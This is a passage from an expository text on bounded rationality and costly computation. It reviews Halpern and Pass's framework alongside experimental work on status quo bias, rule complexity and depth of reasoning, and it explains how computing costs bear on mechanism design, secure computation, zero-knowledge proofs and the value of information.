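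Halpern and colleagues compare this account with an earlier one by the economist Andrea Wilson, who capped memory instead of charging for signals. Wilson's agent has a fixed number of states in which to record an uncertain number of signals, and the best machine of that size can also ignore new information and produce polarisation. Halpern and colleagues consider their own derivation simpler than Wilson's, which holds only in the limit as the expected number of signals grows without bound.

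### Staying with the same health plan

People often keep what they have even when they would not choose it afresh, a tendency called *status quo bias*. Samuelson and Zeckhauser (1988), in *Status Quo Bias in Decision Making*, studied the health plans of 9,185 Harvard employees. In 1980 most employees belonged to a Blue Cross/Blue Shield plan, but several new plans became available over the next few years. The table gives the share of each group who belonged to the original Blue Cross plan in 1986.

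| Age | First enrolled in 1985 or 1986 | First enrolled before 1980 |
|---|---|---|
| 21–31 | 6.4% | 27.4% |
| 32–41 | 12.4% | 33.0% |
| 42–51 | 22.7% | 43.1% |
| 52–61 | 24.7% | 50.0% |

At every age, long-standing members were at least 1.9 times as likely as new members to have the old plan. Fewer than 4% of employees changed plans in a typical year. Samuelson and Zeckhauser estimate that about ten times as many would have had to change for long-standing members' choices to resemble those of new employees.

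One explanation for status quo bias is the cost of analysing alternatives, and Halpern and Pass turn this into a model. The agent's machine decides how many alternatives to analyse, at a cost for each, and must then choose one of these or the status quo, which the agent already knows from experience.

In an invented example, the old plan is worth $800 a year to everyone, a new plan is equally likely to be worth $700 or $1,000, and analysing a plan takes $120 worth of effort. A member of the old plan who analyses the new one ends up with a plan worth $1,000 or $800, which averages $900, or $780 after the cost of analysis. Staying put is better because it yields $800. A new employee has to analyse at least one plan, and chooses the new one because it yields $850 − $120 = $730 on average, compared with $800 − $120 = $680 for the old one. The two make different choices although they have the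 same preferences and the same cost of analysis.

Samuelson and Zeckhauser also found that the bias can be stronger when there are more alternatives, which is surprising because more alternatives mean more chances of finding something better. Halpern and Pass explain it with a set-up cost that rises with the number of alternatives. In the example, suppose that analysing a plan costs only $60 and that each new plan on offer adds a set-up cost of $25. If there is one new plan, analysing it gains a member of the old plan $40 before the set-up cost and $15 after it. If there are three such plans with independent values, a member who analyses them one at a time until one turns out to be worth $1,000 gains an average of $70 before the set-up cost. That cost is now $75, so the member does better not to start analysing them.

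However, the evidence about the number of alternatives comes mainly from a questionnaire, to which the cost of analysis hardly applies. Samuelson and Zeckhauser gave 486 students short descriptions of imaginary decisions. Some students saw all the options presented equally, while others saw one presented as the status quo. When there were four car colours to choose from, 22% chose red if no colour was the status quo, but 53% did if red was. Students needed no analysis to know which colour they liked, and they knew no more about the status quo than about the other options. Samuelson and Zeckhauser conclude that rational explanations of this kind cannot account for their results as a whole. They make a partial exception for a few questions, such as one about dividing a safety budget, where a student might assume that somebody had chosen the existing division for a good reason.

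Explaining the questionnaire results does not require a set-up cost either. Samuelson and Zeckhauser estimate that if two options are equally popular, making one of them the status quo raises its share from 50% to 59%. With four equally popular options, it raises the share from 25% to 38.5%, leaving 20.5% for each of the others. The status quo leads each rival by 18 percentage points in both cases. This lead is relatively larger with four options only because each option starts with a smaller share.

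The cost of analysis is a more convincing explanation for the health plans themselves, because they are complicated to compare. When Blue Cross introduced a cheaper version of its plan, about 5% of all employees moved to it from the original within a year, many more than moved to the unfamiliar plans. The new version was easier to analyse because it was familiar, but it also let members keep their choice of doctor, so a wish to avoid changing doctors could explain the same behaviour.

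Later evidence suggests that the cost of analysis and the cost of switching both matter. *Switching costs, price sensitivity and health plan choice* (2002) found that new employees respond more to differences in premiums than existing employees do, which is consistent with a cost of analysis. It also found that younger, healthier employees were two to four times as sensitive to price as older employees who had recently been in hospital or received a cancer diagnosis. Changing doctors in the middle of treatment is a much greater sacrifice for these patients, but comparing two premiums is no harder for them than for anyone else. Halpern and Pass's complexity function can include a cost of switching, but the explanation then no longer depends on computation.

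## Whether the costs can be measured and the explanations tested

Halpern and Pass themselves raise the objection that a suitable cost might explain anything, not just cooperation, patterned serves and loyalty to a health plan. Given any strategies that machines can carry out, charging each player enough for using anything else makes those strategies *dominant*, meaning that each is best for its player whatever the others do.

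Someone who picks the costs after seeing what a player did can explain any behaviour. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, switching from rock can gain a player at most 2, by turning a loss into a win, so a charge of more than 2 for every program except the one that always plays rock makes always playing rock dominant. Exempting the program that always plays paper instead would make always playing paper dominant.

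Halpern and Pass reply that people do keep using strategies they know are not the best, because changing would be too much trouble. They also call the costs they use, such as the charge for memory, "arguably natural".

Switching costs may be real, but the explanation depends on how large they are in a given case, which remains open. The choice of cost is also open, because natural costs can lead to different equilibria. Tit for tat is an equilibrium under Halpern and Pass's charge for memory but not under Rubinstein's charge for states, and neither charge is obviously more natural.

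Ordinary utility theory has a similar problem, because any choice maximises some utility function. Economists deal with this by estimating preferences from some choices and using them to predict others. Costs of computation need to be estimated and used in the same way, and Halpern and Pass suggest experiments to measure them.

### The price of following a rule

In *What Makes a Rule Complex?*, Oprea (2020) paid people to carry out rules and then measured how much they would give up to avoid carrying them out again. The 275 participants, mostly undergraduates, followed 14 rules such as "choose x until you see a, then switch to y". For each rule, they saw 20 random letters one at a time and typed a response to each letter.

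Participants then named the lowest payment for which they would follow each rule again instead of typing the same letter throughout for $2. A computer drew the actual payment at random between $2 and $6, and assigned the harder rule if the payment was at least the amount named. The amount named affected which rule people got but not what it paid, so they had no reason to exaggerate. The price of a rule is the amount named minus $2.

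Some of the rules correspond to strategies for the prisoner's dilemma, if we read the letters as cooperation and defection:

| Rule | States | Average price | Average time | Runs with a mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grim: switch for good after one defection | 2 | $0.69 | 15 seconds | 1% |
| Tit for tat | 2 | $1.00 | 57 seconds | 8% |
| Tit for tat, but switch only after three defections | 4 | $1.23 | 49 seconds | 7% |
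| Tit for tat, described in twice as many steps | 4 | $1.79 | 73 seconds | 9% |

Across all 14 rules, Oprea found that an extra state added about $0.24 to the price, and an extra transition, which requires people to watch for one more event, added about $0.12. Rules that ended in a state people never had to leave, like grim, had lower prices. The automata literature was therefore right that states and transitions are costly, but states matter more.

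Other results fit the theory less well. Halpern and Pass's equilibrium requires tit for tat to cost no more than unconditional cooperation, but people gave up a dollar on average to avoid its pattern. Counting to three before switching added only $0.23 to that. Counting to 50 would presumably add more, but in this experiment most of the cost came from reacting to the last event, for which Halpern and Pass charge nothing. One could reply that returning a favour is familiar to people while letters on a screen mean nothing to them, and there is some support for this. After ten more runs with one rule, people who had already been making almost no mistakes lowered their price by $0.48, but by only half as much when the same rule came with different letters.

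Halpern and Pass assume that players know what every machine costs, and they say this assumption suits players with enough experience. But experience also lowers the costs, so costs measured on beginners may be too high for the players the theory describes best.

The rule in the last row of the table is a problem for Rubinstein's approach. It always produces the same responses as tit for tat, so a player who minimises states should treat the two as the same. People instead paid $0.79 more to avoid the longer description. They apparently did not simplify the rule, whereas the results on repeated games assume that players remove every unnecessary state.

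The prices may include more than effort. For example, if someone expects to fail 9% of the time, a rule that pays only on success must pay $2.20 to match a sure $2, even if following it takes no effort. That would account for $0.20 of the $1.79 in the last row. Oprea also tested whether people simply wanted to leave early by making everyone in later sessions wait until the whole group had finished. The results were much the same.

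People also differed a great deal. Just under 10% would give up nothing to avoid the average rule, and the standard deviation of people's average prices was $0.91, nearly four times the price of a state. A single cost function for everyone would miss most of this variation. A price per state also doesn't apply to every kind of choice. For example, *Testing models of complexity aversion* (2025) re-analyses choices between lotteries and measures a lottery's complexity by its number of possible outcomes.

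### From letters to games

The strictest test is whether prices from one task predict behaviour in another. According to Oprea, people in repeated prisoner's dilemma experiments use the lenient version of tit for tat less often than grim, as we would expect from the prices in the table. But this is weak evidence, because an opponent can defect twice against the lenient rule without punishment, so people have a good reason to avoid it even if it takes no effort to follow.

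*Complexity and Procedural Choice* (Banovetz and Oprea, 2023) describes a 2014 study in which Jones compared simple prisoner's dilemmas with games that move between several situations, where a player needs a strategy with more states to cooperate. People cooperated less in the more complicated games, as a cost per state predicts, although the games also differed in other ways.

Halpern and Pass propose a more direct test of their explanation. They would give players a counter showing how many rounds remain, like the lap counters used in competitive swimming. If players' behaviour changes, remembering the round number was probably costly.

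Halpern and Pass's model makes a stronger prediction, that the effect of a round counter depends on whether one or both players have it. If both do, neither needs memory to defect in the last round, so both will defect then and, by backward induction, in every earlier round. But if only one player has a counter, both know this, and memory is costly enough, cooperation can survive until the last round, when the player with the counter defects. Rubinstein's view that people do not reason backwards from the end at all suggests that neither arrangement would make much difference. A counter might also reduce cooperation just by reminding people that the game will end, and comparing one counter with two would help to control for this.

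Banovetz and Oprea made a similar comparison in a one-person problem. A player repeatedly chooses between two buttons. Whichever button the player presses first always pays 65 points. The other always pays the same amount too, but this is equally likely to be 0, 65 or 100. After each choice, the game has a 10% chance of ending. From the second choice on, staying with the first button is worth 650 points on average. Trying the other one, and going back if it pays 0, is worth

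(585 + 650 + 1,000)/3 = 745.

The best plan takes four states, because the player must remember which button came first and whether the other has paid 0. A player who always starts with the same button needs only three states and does just as well. Pressing one button forever takes one state.

One group of 60 people had to keep track of all this themselves, while another group of 60 could see on the screen what each button had paid so far. In the first group, 35% used a best plan, compared with 72% in the second. Among people who made at most one mistake in a quiz on the instructions, the shares were 50% and 85%, so confusion about the rules explains little of the difference.

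The way people carried out the best plan is even better evidence. Among players who did well in the quiz and played optimally, 75% of those without help used the three-state version, compared with 21% of those with help. Always starting with the same button earns nothing extra, so players without help probably did it so much more often because they wanted less to keep track of. Banovetz and Oprea also gave some players a distracting second task. These players took twice as long to decide, but their plans did not become systematically simpler.

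These players seem better at keeping the number of states down than the participants in Oprea's experiment who overpaid to avoid a needlessly long version of tit for tat. Oprea's participants followed instructions, whereas these players designed their own plans, so the theory may be more accurate about strategies people invent than about strategies they are given.

The two experiments also suggest that "memory" is too vague a name for the cost. In Oprea's experiment, hiding all but the latest letter and response changed the average price by only about $0.02. Banovetz and Oprea conclude that the cost comes mostly from working out what past events mean for the next choice, and much less from remembering the events. Their display reduced this work by sorting the results by button. A round counter would similarly help a player work out when to defect.

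### Thinking harder when more is at stake

If thinking is costly, people should do more of it when the reward is larger. Alaoui and Penta (2016), in *Endogenous Depth of Reasoning*, model this in games people play without any chance to learn. A player reasons in steps, each a reply to the one before, and stops when the next step would cost more than it is worth.

They tested the model on 120 students at Universitat Pompeu Fabra in Barcelona. Two players each name a whole number from 11 to 20 and receive that many tokens, worth five euro cents each. A player whose number is one below the other's gets 20 more tokens, and if the numbers are the same, both players get 10 more. Somebody who ignores the opponent names 20. One step of reasoning leads to 19, the best reply to 20. A second step leads to 18, and so on down to 11, to which the best reply is also 11.

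Suppose that the first four steps cost a player 1, 2, 4 and 8, and each is worth 3. The player takes two steps and, facing an opponent who seems at least as capable, says 18. If a larger bonus raises the value of each step to 5, the player takes a third step and says 17. (These costs are made up. Alaoui and Penta's main predictions hold for a wide range of costs and values, and they do not claim that people consciously weigh one against the other.)

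The experiment varied the bonus and the opponent. In some sessions, students knew whether the other player studied sciences or humanities, and in others whether that player had scored high or low on a test. Alaoui and Penta found that students chose lower numbers when the bonus was larger and when they expected a more sophisticated opponent, as the model predicts.

However, a larger bonus can lower the chosen number without any extra thought. Imagine a player who thinks the opponent has a 60% chance of saying 19 and a 40% chance of saying 20. With a bonus of 20, saying 19 is worth

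19 + 0.4 × 20 + 0.6 × 10 = 33

tokens on average, and saying 18 is worth 18 + 0.6 × 20 = 30. With a bonus of 80, the two are worth 57 and 66, so the player switches to 18 although their beliefs are the same and they have taken no further steps. Alaoui and Penta's simplest model avoids this because its players are sure how far the opponent will reason. *Reasoning about others’ reasoning* makes a related criticism, which is that the bonus rose for both players at once. A student might have named a lower number only because they expected the opponent to think harder.

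Alaoui and Penta also addressed the objection that the costs are arbitrary. They fitted a version of their model with one free parameter to a single game from a well-known set of experiments by Goeree and Holt, then used it to predict behaviour in the others. The games were quite varied, including matching pennies and coordination games, and the predictions were close to the data. Matching the data this way is much harder than choosing a new cost for each game.

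In *Cost-Benefit Analysis in Reasoning*, Alaoui and Penta (2022) ask what conditions a person's decisions to stop thinking must meet for some set of costs and benefits to fit them. In an earlier version, they call these conditions "weak and intuitive". Weak conditions let such models apply widely, but they also mean that a good fit is weak evidence for them. The cases that the cost-benefit approach does not seem to fit are more informative. Alaoui and Penta include among these choking under pressure, when people perform worse because more is at stake, and aversion to thinking itself.

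### Biases from a small memory

A cap on memory can produce some of the same biases as a charge for reading evidence. In Andrea Wilson's model, which Halpern and colleagues review, the world is either good or bad and never changes. An agent receives one signal per round and makes one decision when the signals stop. They could stop after any round but usually continue for a long time. An agent with unlimited memory would count the signals of each kind. Wilson works out what the best automaton with a fixed number of states does.

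The automaton's states form a line, from the strongest belief that the world is good to the strongest belief that it is bad. It changes state only in response to the strongest signal for each side. At either end of the line, a signal for the other side rarely moves it.

For example, suppose there are five states, numbered from 0 (good) to 4 (bad), and Ann starts in state 1 and Bob in state 2. The first strong signal is "good", so Ann moves to 0 and Bob to 1. The next three are "bad". Bob moves a step each time and ends in state 4. If each "bad" signal has a one in ten chance of moving Ann out of state 0, there is a 73% chance that she is still there after all three, in which case she and Bob have reached opposite conclusions from the same four signals.

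An experiment could distinguish Wilson's agent from one who pays to read. The agent who pays to read stops at some point and misses the remaining evidence, strong or weak. Wilson's agent keeps receiving signals, but misses weak ones throughout and resists strong ones once it has reached an extreme memory state. We could give two groups the same items in opposite orders and make everyone read every item, for example by having them copy each one out. Both groups should reach the same conclusions if reading costs are the whole explanation, but the order should still matter if memory is the constraint. The cap on memory can therefore also explain why people who have read everything might give more weight to what they read first.

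Halpern and colleagues extend the capped model to a world that changes. Their agent chooses between a safe action with a payoff of 0 and a risky one with a payoff of 1 in good times and −1 in bad times, and it gets signals only when it takes the risky action. In its lowest state, their automaton plays safe but occasionally tries the risky action. It then moves up when a signal strongly suggests good times and down when a signal strongly suggests bad ones. In a simulation where the world changed about once in 1,000 rounds, the automaton averaged more than 0.4 per round with five states and more than 0.15 with two. An agent who always knew whether times were good or bad would average 0.5.

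They compare these automata with people's behaviour in contests that Erev, Ert and Roth organised. Researchers submitted models to predict how people choose between a safe option and a risky one whose payoff depends on other players' unseen actions. The most successful model assumed that people sometimes try the other option at random, sometimes repeat their last choice, and sometimes choose whatever did best in a small sample of past results. The automata have a counterpart to each habit, since they explore from the safe state, ignore most signals, and keep a rough record of recent ones.

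The resemblance to the winning model is encouraging, but it is weaker evidence than predicting the contest data directly. The modeller also has many choices to make about the automata, including the number of states, which signals count, and how often the agent explores. Capping complexity therefore has a milder version of the same problem as charging for it. Wilson's model leaves fewer choices, since the automaton must be the best of its size. Halpern and colleagues could not find the best automaton for a changing world, although they prove that theirs comes close when it has many states and the world changes rarely enough.

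Complexity theory offers a reason to expect such costs that doesn't depend on observing behaviour. Liu (2026), in *On the Complexity of Bayesian Signal Processing*, considers agents who know how a signal arises but must work out what it implies. A regulator might know how a drug trial was designed without knowing how likely each result would be if the drug were unsafe. Liu proves, given a standard assumption in computer science, that no fast method can always find the best action unless one action is best in every state of the world. This is true even if there are only two possible signals. Simulating samples works when the number of signals is limited and it is enough to do approximately well most of the time. The theorem supports charging people in a model for interpreting evidence, but it concerns how quickly the hardest cases become harder, so it can't be used to calculate the cost of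 reading a newspaper article.

### Telling a charge from a cap

Halpern and colleagues note that a suitable charge for states can make an agent choose any particular automaton, so no observation could favour a cap on the number of states over every possible charge. But one can distinguish a cap from a charge that rises gradually, such as a fixed charge per state.

The simplest way to tell a charge for complexity from a cap on it is to raise the stakes, which affects the choice of strategy only under a charge. In the stopping game, an agent who decides beforehand how many signals to read, and should read five at a cost of 0.02 each, should read eleven if the prize doubles. Wilson's agent, who faces a cap, would use the same automaton as before.

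The same test would work for Banovetz and Oprea's button experiment. More people may have used the best plan with the display because it lowered the price of keeping track, or because it freed some of a fixed capacity. If each point were worth ten times as much and players still had no display, the share using a best plan should rise above 35% under a price per state but stay the same under a cap. Alaoui and Penta's finding that people choose lower numbers when the bonus is larger favours a gradual charge, although uncertainty about the opponent could produce the same result.

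Oprea's prices are better evidence for a charge. One of the most expensive rules had four states, each with its own instructions. People who made at most one mistake across all 14 rules could evidently follow rules of this size, yet they gave up $1.28 on average to avoid this one. If their only constraint were a limit on the number of states, they would have had no reason to pay to avoid it.

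## Mechanisms, protocols and information for players who pay to compute

The designer of an auction, an election or a cryptographic protocol usually knows even less than an experimenter about the participants' computing costs. Halpern and Pass nevertheless argue that their framework can guide design as well as explain behaviour. Their main example is a definition of security that requires a protocol to work for almost any costs and payoffs the players might have, so the designer does not have to measure them.

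### Games with a mediator

In many designs, players send messages to a trusted party, such as an auctioneer or a returning officer, and get something back. Halpern and Pass call this party a *mediator* and model it as another Turing machine. At each stage, every player's machine sends the mediator a message, the mediator replies to each, and the players then act. A machine's view now includes the messages it reads, so reading a long message can reduce the player's utility.

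Direct conversation between players, which economists call *cheap talk*, fits the same model, with a mediator that only forwards messages. Repeated games fit too, if nature acts as the mediator and passes on each player's moves.

### How the revelation principle fails

By the *revelation principle*, a standard result, for any mediator and any equilibrium of the game with that mediator, there is a second mediator that gives players the same outcomes and with which it is an equilibrium for them to report their types truthfully and follow its recommendations. Suppose that in an equilibrium of a sealed-bid auction, everyone bids half of what the item is worth to them. The second mediator asks bidders for their values and halves them, so a bidder who values the item at €80 reports 80 and the mediator enters a bid of €40. A bidder who gained by lying to this mediator could have gained by bidding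 differently in the original auction, which is impossible in equilibrium. Designers therefore need to compare only mechanisms in which telling the truth is an equilibrium.

This assumes that reporting a whole type costs nothing. In Halpern and Pass's counterexample, two players each receive a string of n bits. The strings are either identical or match in at most k places. Each player wins 1 for correctly saying which, but only if that player has sent fewer than k + 2 bits.

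Let n be 100 and k be 3, so the limit is four bits. If both players send their first four bits to a mediator that compares them, they always win, because two strings that match in at most three places must differ in at least one of the first four. Nobody can get more than 1, so this is an equilibrium. A player who reports truthfully has to send all 100 bits, which is over the limit, and gets 0. Sending nothing and guessing the more likely answer wins at least half the time, so truthful reporting is not an equilibrium, whatever the mediator does with the reports.

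The failure is less complete if each bit a player sends lowers their payoff by c instead. Suppose the two cases are equally likely and the mediator answers only players who send the whole string. Reporting truthfully earns 1 − 100c and guessing earns 0.5, so telling the truth is an equilibrium if c is at most 0.005. But when c is 0.005, getting an answer lowers each player's payoff by 0.50, when it would lower it by only 0.02 if the mediator asked for four bits. A designer who considered only truthful mechanisms would therefore miss a much better one.

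Conitzer and Sandholm (2004), in *Computational criticisms of the revelation principle*, had already made a similar point without this formal model. Larson and Sandholm, in *Strategic Deliberation and Truthful Revelation*, study agents who have to work out their own preferences. A company bidding for a mine, for instance, may need weeks of analysis to find out what the mine is worth to it. Until then, it does not know the type that a mechanism may require it to report.

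### Replacing the mediator with a protocol

Trusted mediators are hard to find, so cryptographers look for protocols that let players do without them. Suppose three people want to count their yes votes without revealing who voted yes. Each picks three random digits whose sum ends in 1 for a yes or 0 for a no. A yes could become 7, 6 and 8, which add up to 21. Each voter keeps one digit and sends one to each of the others. Everyone then adds the three digits they hold and announces the last digit of the sum. The last digit of the sum of the three announced digits is the number of yes votes.

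The messages a voter receives are random, except that they must produce the right total. Someone who knew only the result could have made up messages just like these, so the voter learns nothing else from them.

Cryptographers use this idea to define *secure computation*. A protocol is secure if, for every adversary who controls some of the players, there is a *simulator* that deals only with the mediator and still reproduces what the adversary sees and the outputs everyone gets. No test, called a *distinguisher*, may tell the two situations apart except with a small probability. The voting protocol above is not secure in this sense, because the last voter to announce a digit can choose it to produce any total. Full protocols include checks against this.

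This definition does not address whether honest players want to follow the protocol. Game theorists study this question for protocols that replace mediators, but they traditionally ignore the cost of computing. Halpern and Pass combine the two concerns in *universal implementation*. A protocol universally implements a mediator if, in every game where it is an equilibrium for players to give the mediator their true inputs and output its reply, it is an equilibrium for them to run the protocol on the same inputs. These games include those in which computation is costly.

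Privacy follows from this requirement, although the definition does not mention it. Suppose a protocol shows Bob the prime factors of a large number when the mediator would give him only the number. In some game, Bob can use the factors to harm Alice. She would then use the mediator but not the protocol, so the protocol does not meet the definition. The argument holds only if computation is costly, since otherwise Bob could find the factors himself.

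The formal definition also allows for groups of players who cheat together, for faster computers and for small errors. It starts from a mediator, a class of games, a list of groups that might cheat, and a limit p on how much faster the players' computers might become. Suppose that honest use of the mediator is an equilibrium that none of the groups would gain by leaving, even after any upgrade within the limit p. The protocol must then meet two conditions:

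- no group can gain more than ε by departing from the protocol;
- for every combination of types, the protocol produces each possible outcome with the same probability as the mediator does.

A *strong* universal implementation also requires that if doing nothing is a group's best choice when the others use the mediator, again even after an upgrade, then doing nothing is within ε of its best choice when the others run the protocol.

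### The theorem linking the two definitions

Ordinary secure computation limits only the simulator's worst-case running time, which is not enough when players pay for each run. Suppose an adversary takes 10 steps in 99 runs out of 100 and 1,000 steps in the other, while its simulator always takes 1,000. At 0.001 a step, the adversary pays about 0.02 on average and the simulator pays 1. Cheating in the protocol might then be worthwhile even though the corresponding way of cheating the mediator is too expensive.

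Silvio Micali and Rafael Pass had earlier defined *precise* secure computation, which limits the simulator's running time in each run according to the adversary's. If the adversary took t steps on inputs of length n, the simulator may take at most p(n, t) steps to reproduce that run. Halpern and Pass use a weaker version that allows a different simulator for each distinguisher and each distribution of inputs. The simulator may also occasionally exceed the time limit, but this counts towards the error. Halpern and Pass also allow any complexity function in place of the number of steps.

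Their theorem is that a protocol is secure in this weak, precise sense if and only if it is a strong universal implementation of the mediator, with the same p and almost the same error. It covers all games that meet these conditions:

- players can use any Turing machine that eventually stops;
- payoffs lie between 0 and 1;
- no player or group ever prefers more computation to less;
- all the games share one complexity function, which gives complexity 0 only to the machine that does nothing.

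Going from security to implementation, or back, requires honest participation to have the same fixed complexity on every input, whether players use the mediator or the protocol. Going from security to implementation also requires the protocol to treat players who send nothing as if they had entered a blank input. Going from implementation to security also requires that moving output from one tape to another add no complexity, and a protocol that implements the mediator with some error is then secure with any larger error.

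To see why security leads to implementation, suppose a group could gain more than ε by cheating in the protocol. Its simulator would produce nearly the same outcomes with the mediator, at a complexity within the limit p in almost every run. On a computer faster by that factor, the simulator's complexity is no greater than that of the original cheating. The group would gain by cheating the mediator after an upgrade, which contradicts the assumption that honest use of the mediator survives upgrades.

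For the other direction, suppose the protocol is insecure. For example, an adversary can pass some test 75% of the time in the protocol, but no simulator with a similar running time can pass it more than 60% of the time with the mediator. We can build a game that pays 1 for passing this test with little enough computation and 0.6 for doing nothing. Doing nothing is then a best choice with the mediator, but in the protocol the adversary earns 0.75 on average, 0.15 more than by doing nothing. The protocol therefore cannot be a strong implementation with an error below 0.15.

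The condition that taking part always has the same complexity looks hard to meet, because a protocol normally takes more work than sending one message to a mediator. Halpern and Pass suggest making the first T steps free, or charging players as much for using the mediator as for running the protocol. If players cared about every step, the protocol would have to be the fastest possible, and computer scientists can prove that an algorithm is the fastest possible in only a few cases. With a coarse enough measure of complexity, existing protocols meet the conditions with no error as long as fewer than a third of the players cheat, so ten players can replace a mediator if at most three of them might cheat together.

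Halpern and Pass acknowledge that their theorem may look like a negative result, because it implies that rational players are no easier to design for than malicious ones. We should expect this from a definition that covers almost every game, since some game will reward a player for any harm a malicious one might do. The definition also guarantees only that honest behaviour remains an equilibrium. The protocol may introduce equilibria that did not exist with the mediator, and players could end up in one of them. Sergei Izmalkov, Matt Lepinski and Micali proposed a stronger notion that rules this out, but nobody can achieve it under the standard assumptions about computers and communication.

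### Designing for particular players

A designer who knows more about the players can use simpler protocols. Suppose honest players always get 0.5, successful cheats get at most 1, and a player whose cheating comes to light gets 0. A protocol that catches cheats half the time is then good enough, because cheating earns at most 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5. More generally, if honesty pays β and punishment leaves a cheat with α, the protocol has to catch cheats with probability at least

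(1 − β)/(1 − α).

With β = 0.8 and α = 0.2, one time in four is enough.

In their 2008 version, Halpern and Pass require only that honest players get β on average, but in 2010 they require a guaranteed payoff. The difference matters if a player can predict the payoff from honesty. Suppose honesty yields 0 or 1 with equal probability, and a player cheats only after predicting a 0. Cheating raises the payoff in those cases from 0 to as much as 0.5, and the player's average from 0.5 to as much as 0.75.

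Punishment also helps with fairness. For many functions, no secure two-player protocol can ensure that either both players get the output or neither does, because one player can stop after seeing the result. If the other player can punish this, the first no longer benefits from stopping early.

Halpern and Pass also suggest using the cost of computation as a design tool. Suppose Alice and Bob want to find out whether they love each other, and the answer is yes only if both enter yes. Yoav Shoham and Moshe Tennenholtz pointed out that even a trusted mediator may not get truthful inputs. A player whose truthful input is no already knows the answer, and may prefer to enter yes to mislead the other. Halpern and Pass propose a protocol in which a player must solve a computational puzzle to enter yes, and neither player can see whether the other solved one.

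If misleading the other person is worth 1 and learning the answer is worth 10, a puzzle that costs 3 to solve makes both kinds of player honest. But the same puzzle costs only 0.60 for someone whose computer is five times as fast, so that person would lie. One puzzle can keep both Alice and Bob honest only if it costs each of them between 1 and 10, so neither computer can be more than ten times as fast as the other. Unlike the protocol for all games, this one requires measuring costs. Halpern and Pass present it as an idea to develop rather than a finished protocol.

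### The value of help with a computation

In Good's theorem about evidence, the value of information is how much it improves the agent's choice. Halpern and Pass apply the same idea to information that makes a computation easier. In their example, a safe contains a secret number from 1 to 1,000, which is worth $1,000,000 to the agent. The safe's combination has 40 binary digits, and the agent has time to try about a million (2^20) combinations.

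Learning the first 20 digits of the combination says nothing about the secret number. In the standard theory it is therefore worthless, since an agent who can compute for free would try all 2^40 combinations anyway. With limited time, the agent's chance of opening the safe is 2^20/2^40, or about one in a million, and the attempt is worth

2^−20 × $1,000,000 ≈ $0.95.

Once the agent knows the first 20 digits, it can try all 2^20 remaining combinations. The attempt is now worth $1,000,000, so the 20 digits are worth about $999,999.05.

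Most of this value comes from the last few digits, because each one doubles the chance of success:

| Digits known | Value of the attempt |
|---|---|
| 0 | $0.95 |
| 10 | $977 |
| 15 | $31,250 |
| 19 | $500,000 |
| 20 | $1,000,000 |

A 21st digit would add nothing, because the time limit works like a cap on computation. The result is different if there is no time limit but each try costs $1. With 19 digits known, a full search takes more than a million tries on average, so the search is not worth starting and the 19 digits are worth nothing. With 20 digits known, it takes about 524,000 tries on average and leaves a profit of about $476,000. A 21st digit would now save about $262,000 more.

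The general formula is Good's, with machines in place of acts:

E[max over M of E(u_M | q)] − max over M of E(u_M),

where q is what the agent learns and u_M is the utility of using machine M, including its complexity. (If there is no best machine, the maximum is the value that the machines can approach as closely as we like.) The agent learns q first and then picks a machine to suit it.

The same formula gives the value of learning a good algorithm. In the primality bet, a right answer pays 10 and passing pays 1. Suppose that a wrong answer loses 10 and the numbers are below 2^40. If every number is equally likely, always saying "composite" already earns about 9.25, so a fast and reliable test is worth only about 0.75. If primes and composites are equally likely, an agent who knows no useful test does best by passing, and the same test is worth 9.

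Halpern and Pass describe this measure as related, but not identical, to the computer scientist Eric Horvitz's *value of computation*. Horvitz, who credits Good with first including the cost of computation in a theory of rational choice, studied when an agent should stop deliberating and act. The value of computation is what an agent gains by computing more with what it already has. In the safe example, a million tries without any digits are worth $0.95, less the cost of making them. The value of computational information in that example is what the agent should pay somebody else for the digits.

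### Conversations and zero-knowledge proofs

Sometimes an agent can ask questions instead of receiving a fixed piece of information. Suppose an agent gets 100 for correctly guessing a number from 1 to 100. A blind guess is worth 1 on average. An agent who can ask seven yes-or-no questions can halve the range each time and find the number, so the conversation is worth 99.

Now suppose the informant sends the product of two large primes, and reveals the number only if the agent replies with the factors. The agent can still learn the number, but if factoring costs 60, the conversation is worth only 39, and if it costs more than 99, the conversation is worth nothing. Halpern and Pass therefore define the value of a conversation as the most the agent can earn with the informant, after all computing costs, minus the most it can earn alone. Unlike in the safe example, the agent chooses a single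 machine before the conversation starts, and that machine decides what to ask, interprets the replies and acts on them.

This gives a new interpretation of *zero-knowledge proofs*, in which a prover convinces a verifier that a statement is true without revealing anything else. In a familiar illustration, a colour-blind verifier holds a red ball and a green ball that look the same to them. The verifier puts the balls behind their back, chooses whether to swap them, and shows them again, and the prover says whether they were swapped. If the balls were the same colour, the prover would have about a one in a million chance of being right 20 times in a row. The verifier does not learn which ball is red, and already knew each correct answer. Someone who already believed that the colours differed could have written down the whole conversation without the prover.

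As in secure computation, a simulator makes this idea exact by reproducing the verifier's side of the conversation without the prover. The proof has precision p if the simulator needs at most p(n, t) steps to reproduce a conversation in which the verifier took t steps. Halpern and Pass prove that such a conversation is worth no more to the verifier than a computer that is faster by at most p. The verifier could run the simulator instead of talking to the prover, and on the faster computer this would take no longer than the conversation did.

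Suppose the verifier faces the earlier primality bet, in which a computer twice as fast raised the best payoff from $1 to $1.25. If the simulator takes at most twice as long as the verifier, talking to the prover can be worth at most 25 cents. If computation is free, neither a faster computer nor talking to the prover is worth anything.

The theorem applies to verifiers who never prefer to compute more and who already know that the statement is true, so it leaves out the value of being convinced. They must also know the output and complexity of every machine on every input, so the theorem does not cover an agent who is unsure whether a program works. Halpern and Pass built their one-person model to allow this kind of uncertainty. For an unsure agent, even a zero-knowledge conversation might be valuable as evidence about which programs to trust.

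## Who pays for choosing the machine

None of the models that charge for complexity also charges the player for working out which machine is best. In 1954 Savage considered treating calculation as an act that a person must decide on, but suspected that this would lead to "fruitless and endless regression". Conlisk quotes the remark in *Why Bounded Rationality?* and adds that hardly anyone had followed it up. By 1996 Conlisk could find only three papers that discussed the problem in any detail.

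The argument behind Savage's worry runs as follows:

1. Finding the best action can cost more than it gains, so a rational agent should count the cost of calculation.
2. An agent who counts this cost needs the machine that earns the most after costs.
3. Finding that machine is also a calculation. It is usually harder than finding the best action, because the agent must know what each machine would do and cost, as well as what each action is worth.
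4. If the agent gets the answer for free, the theory still assumes an ideal calculator, who now picks machines instead of actions.
5. If the agent has to pay for the answer, they need a good way of looking for it, and choosing one is another calculation that raises the same question.

Conlisk writes P for the original problem and F(P) for the same problem with the cost of solving P included. Solving F(P) also has a cost, and including that cost gives F(F(P)), and so on. The sequence ends only if the agent calculates for free at some level.

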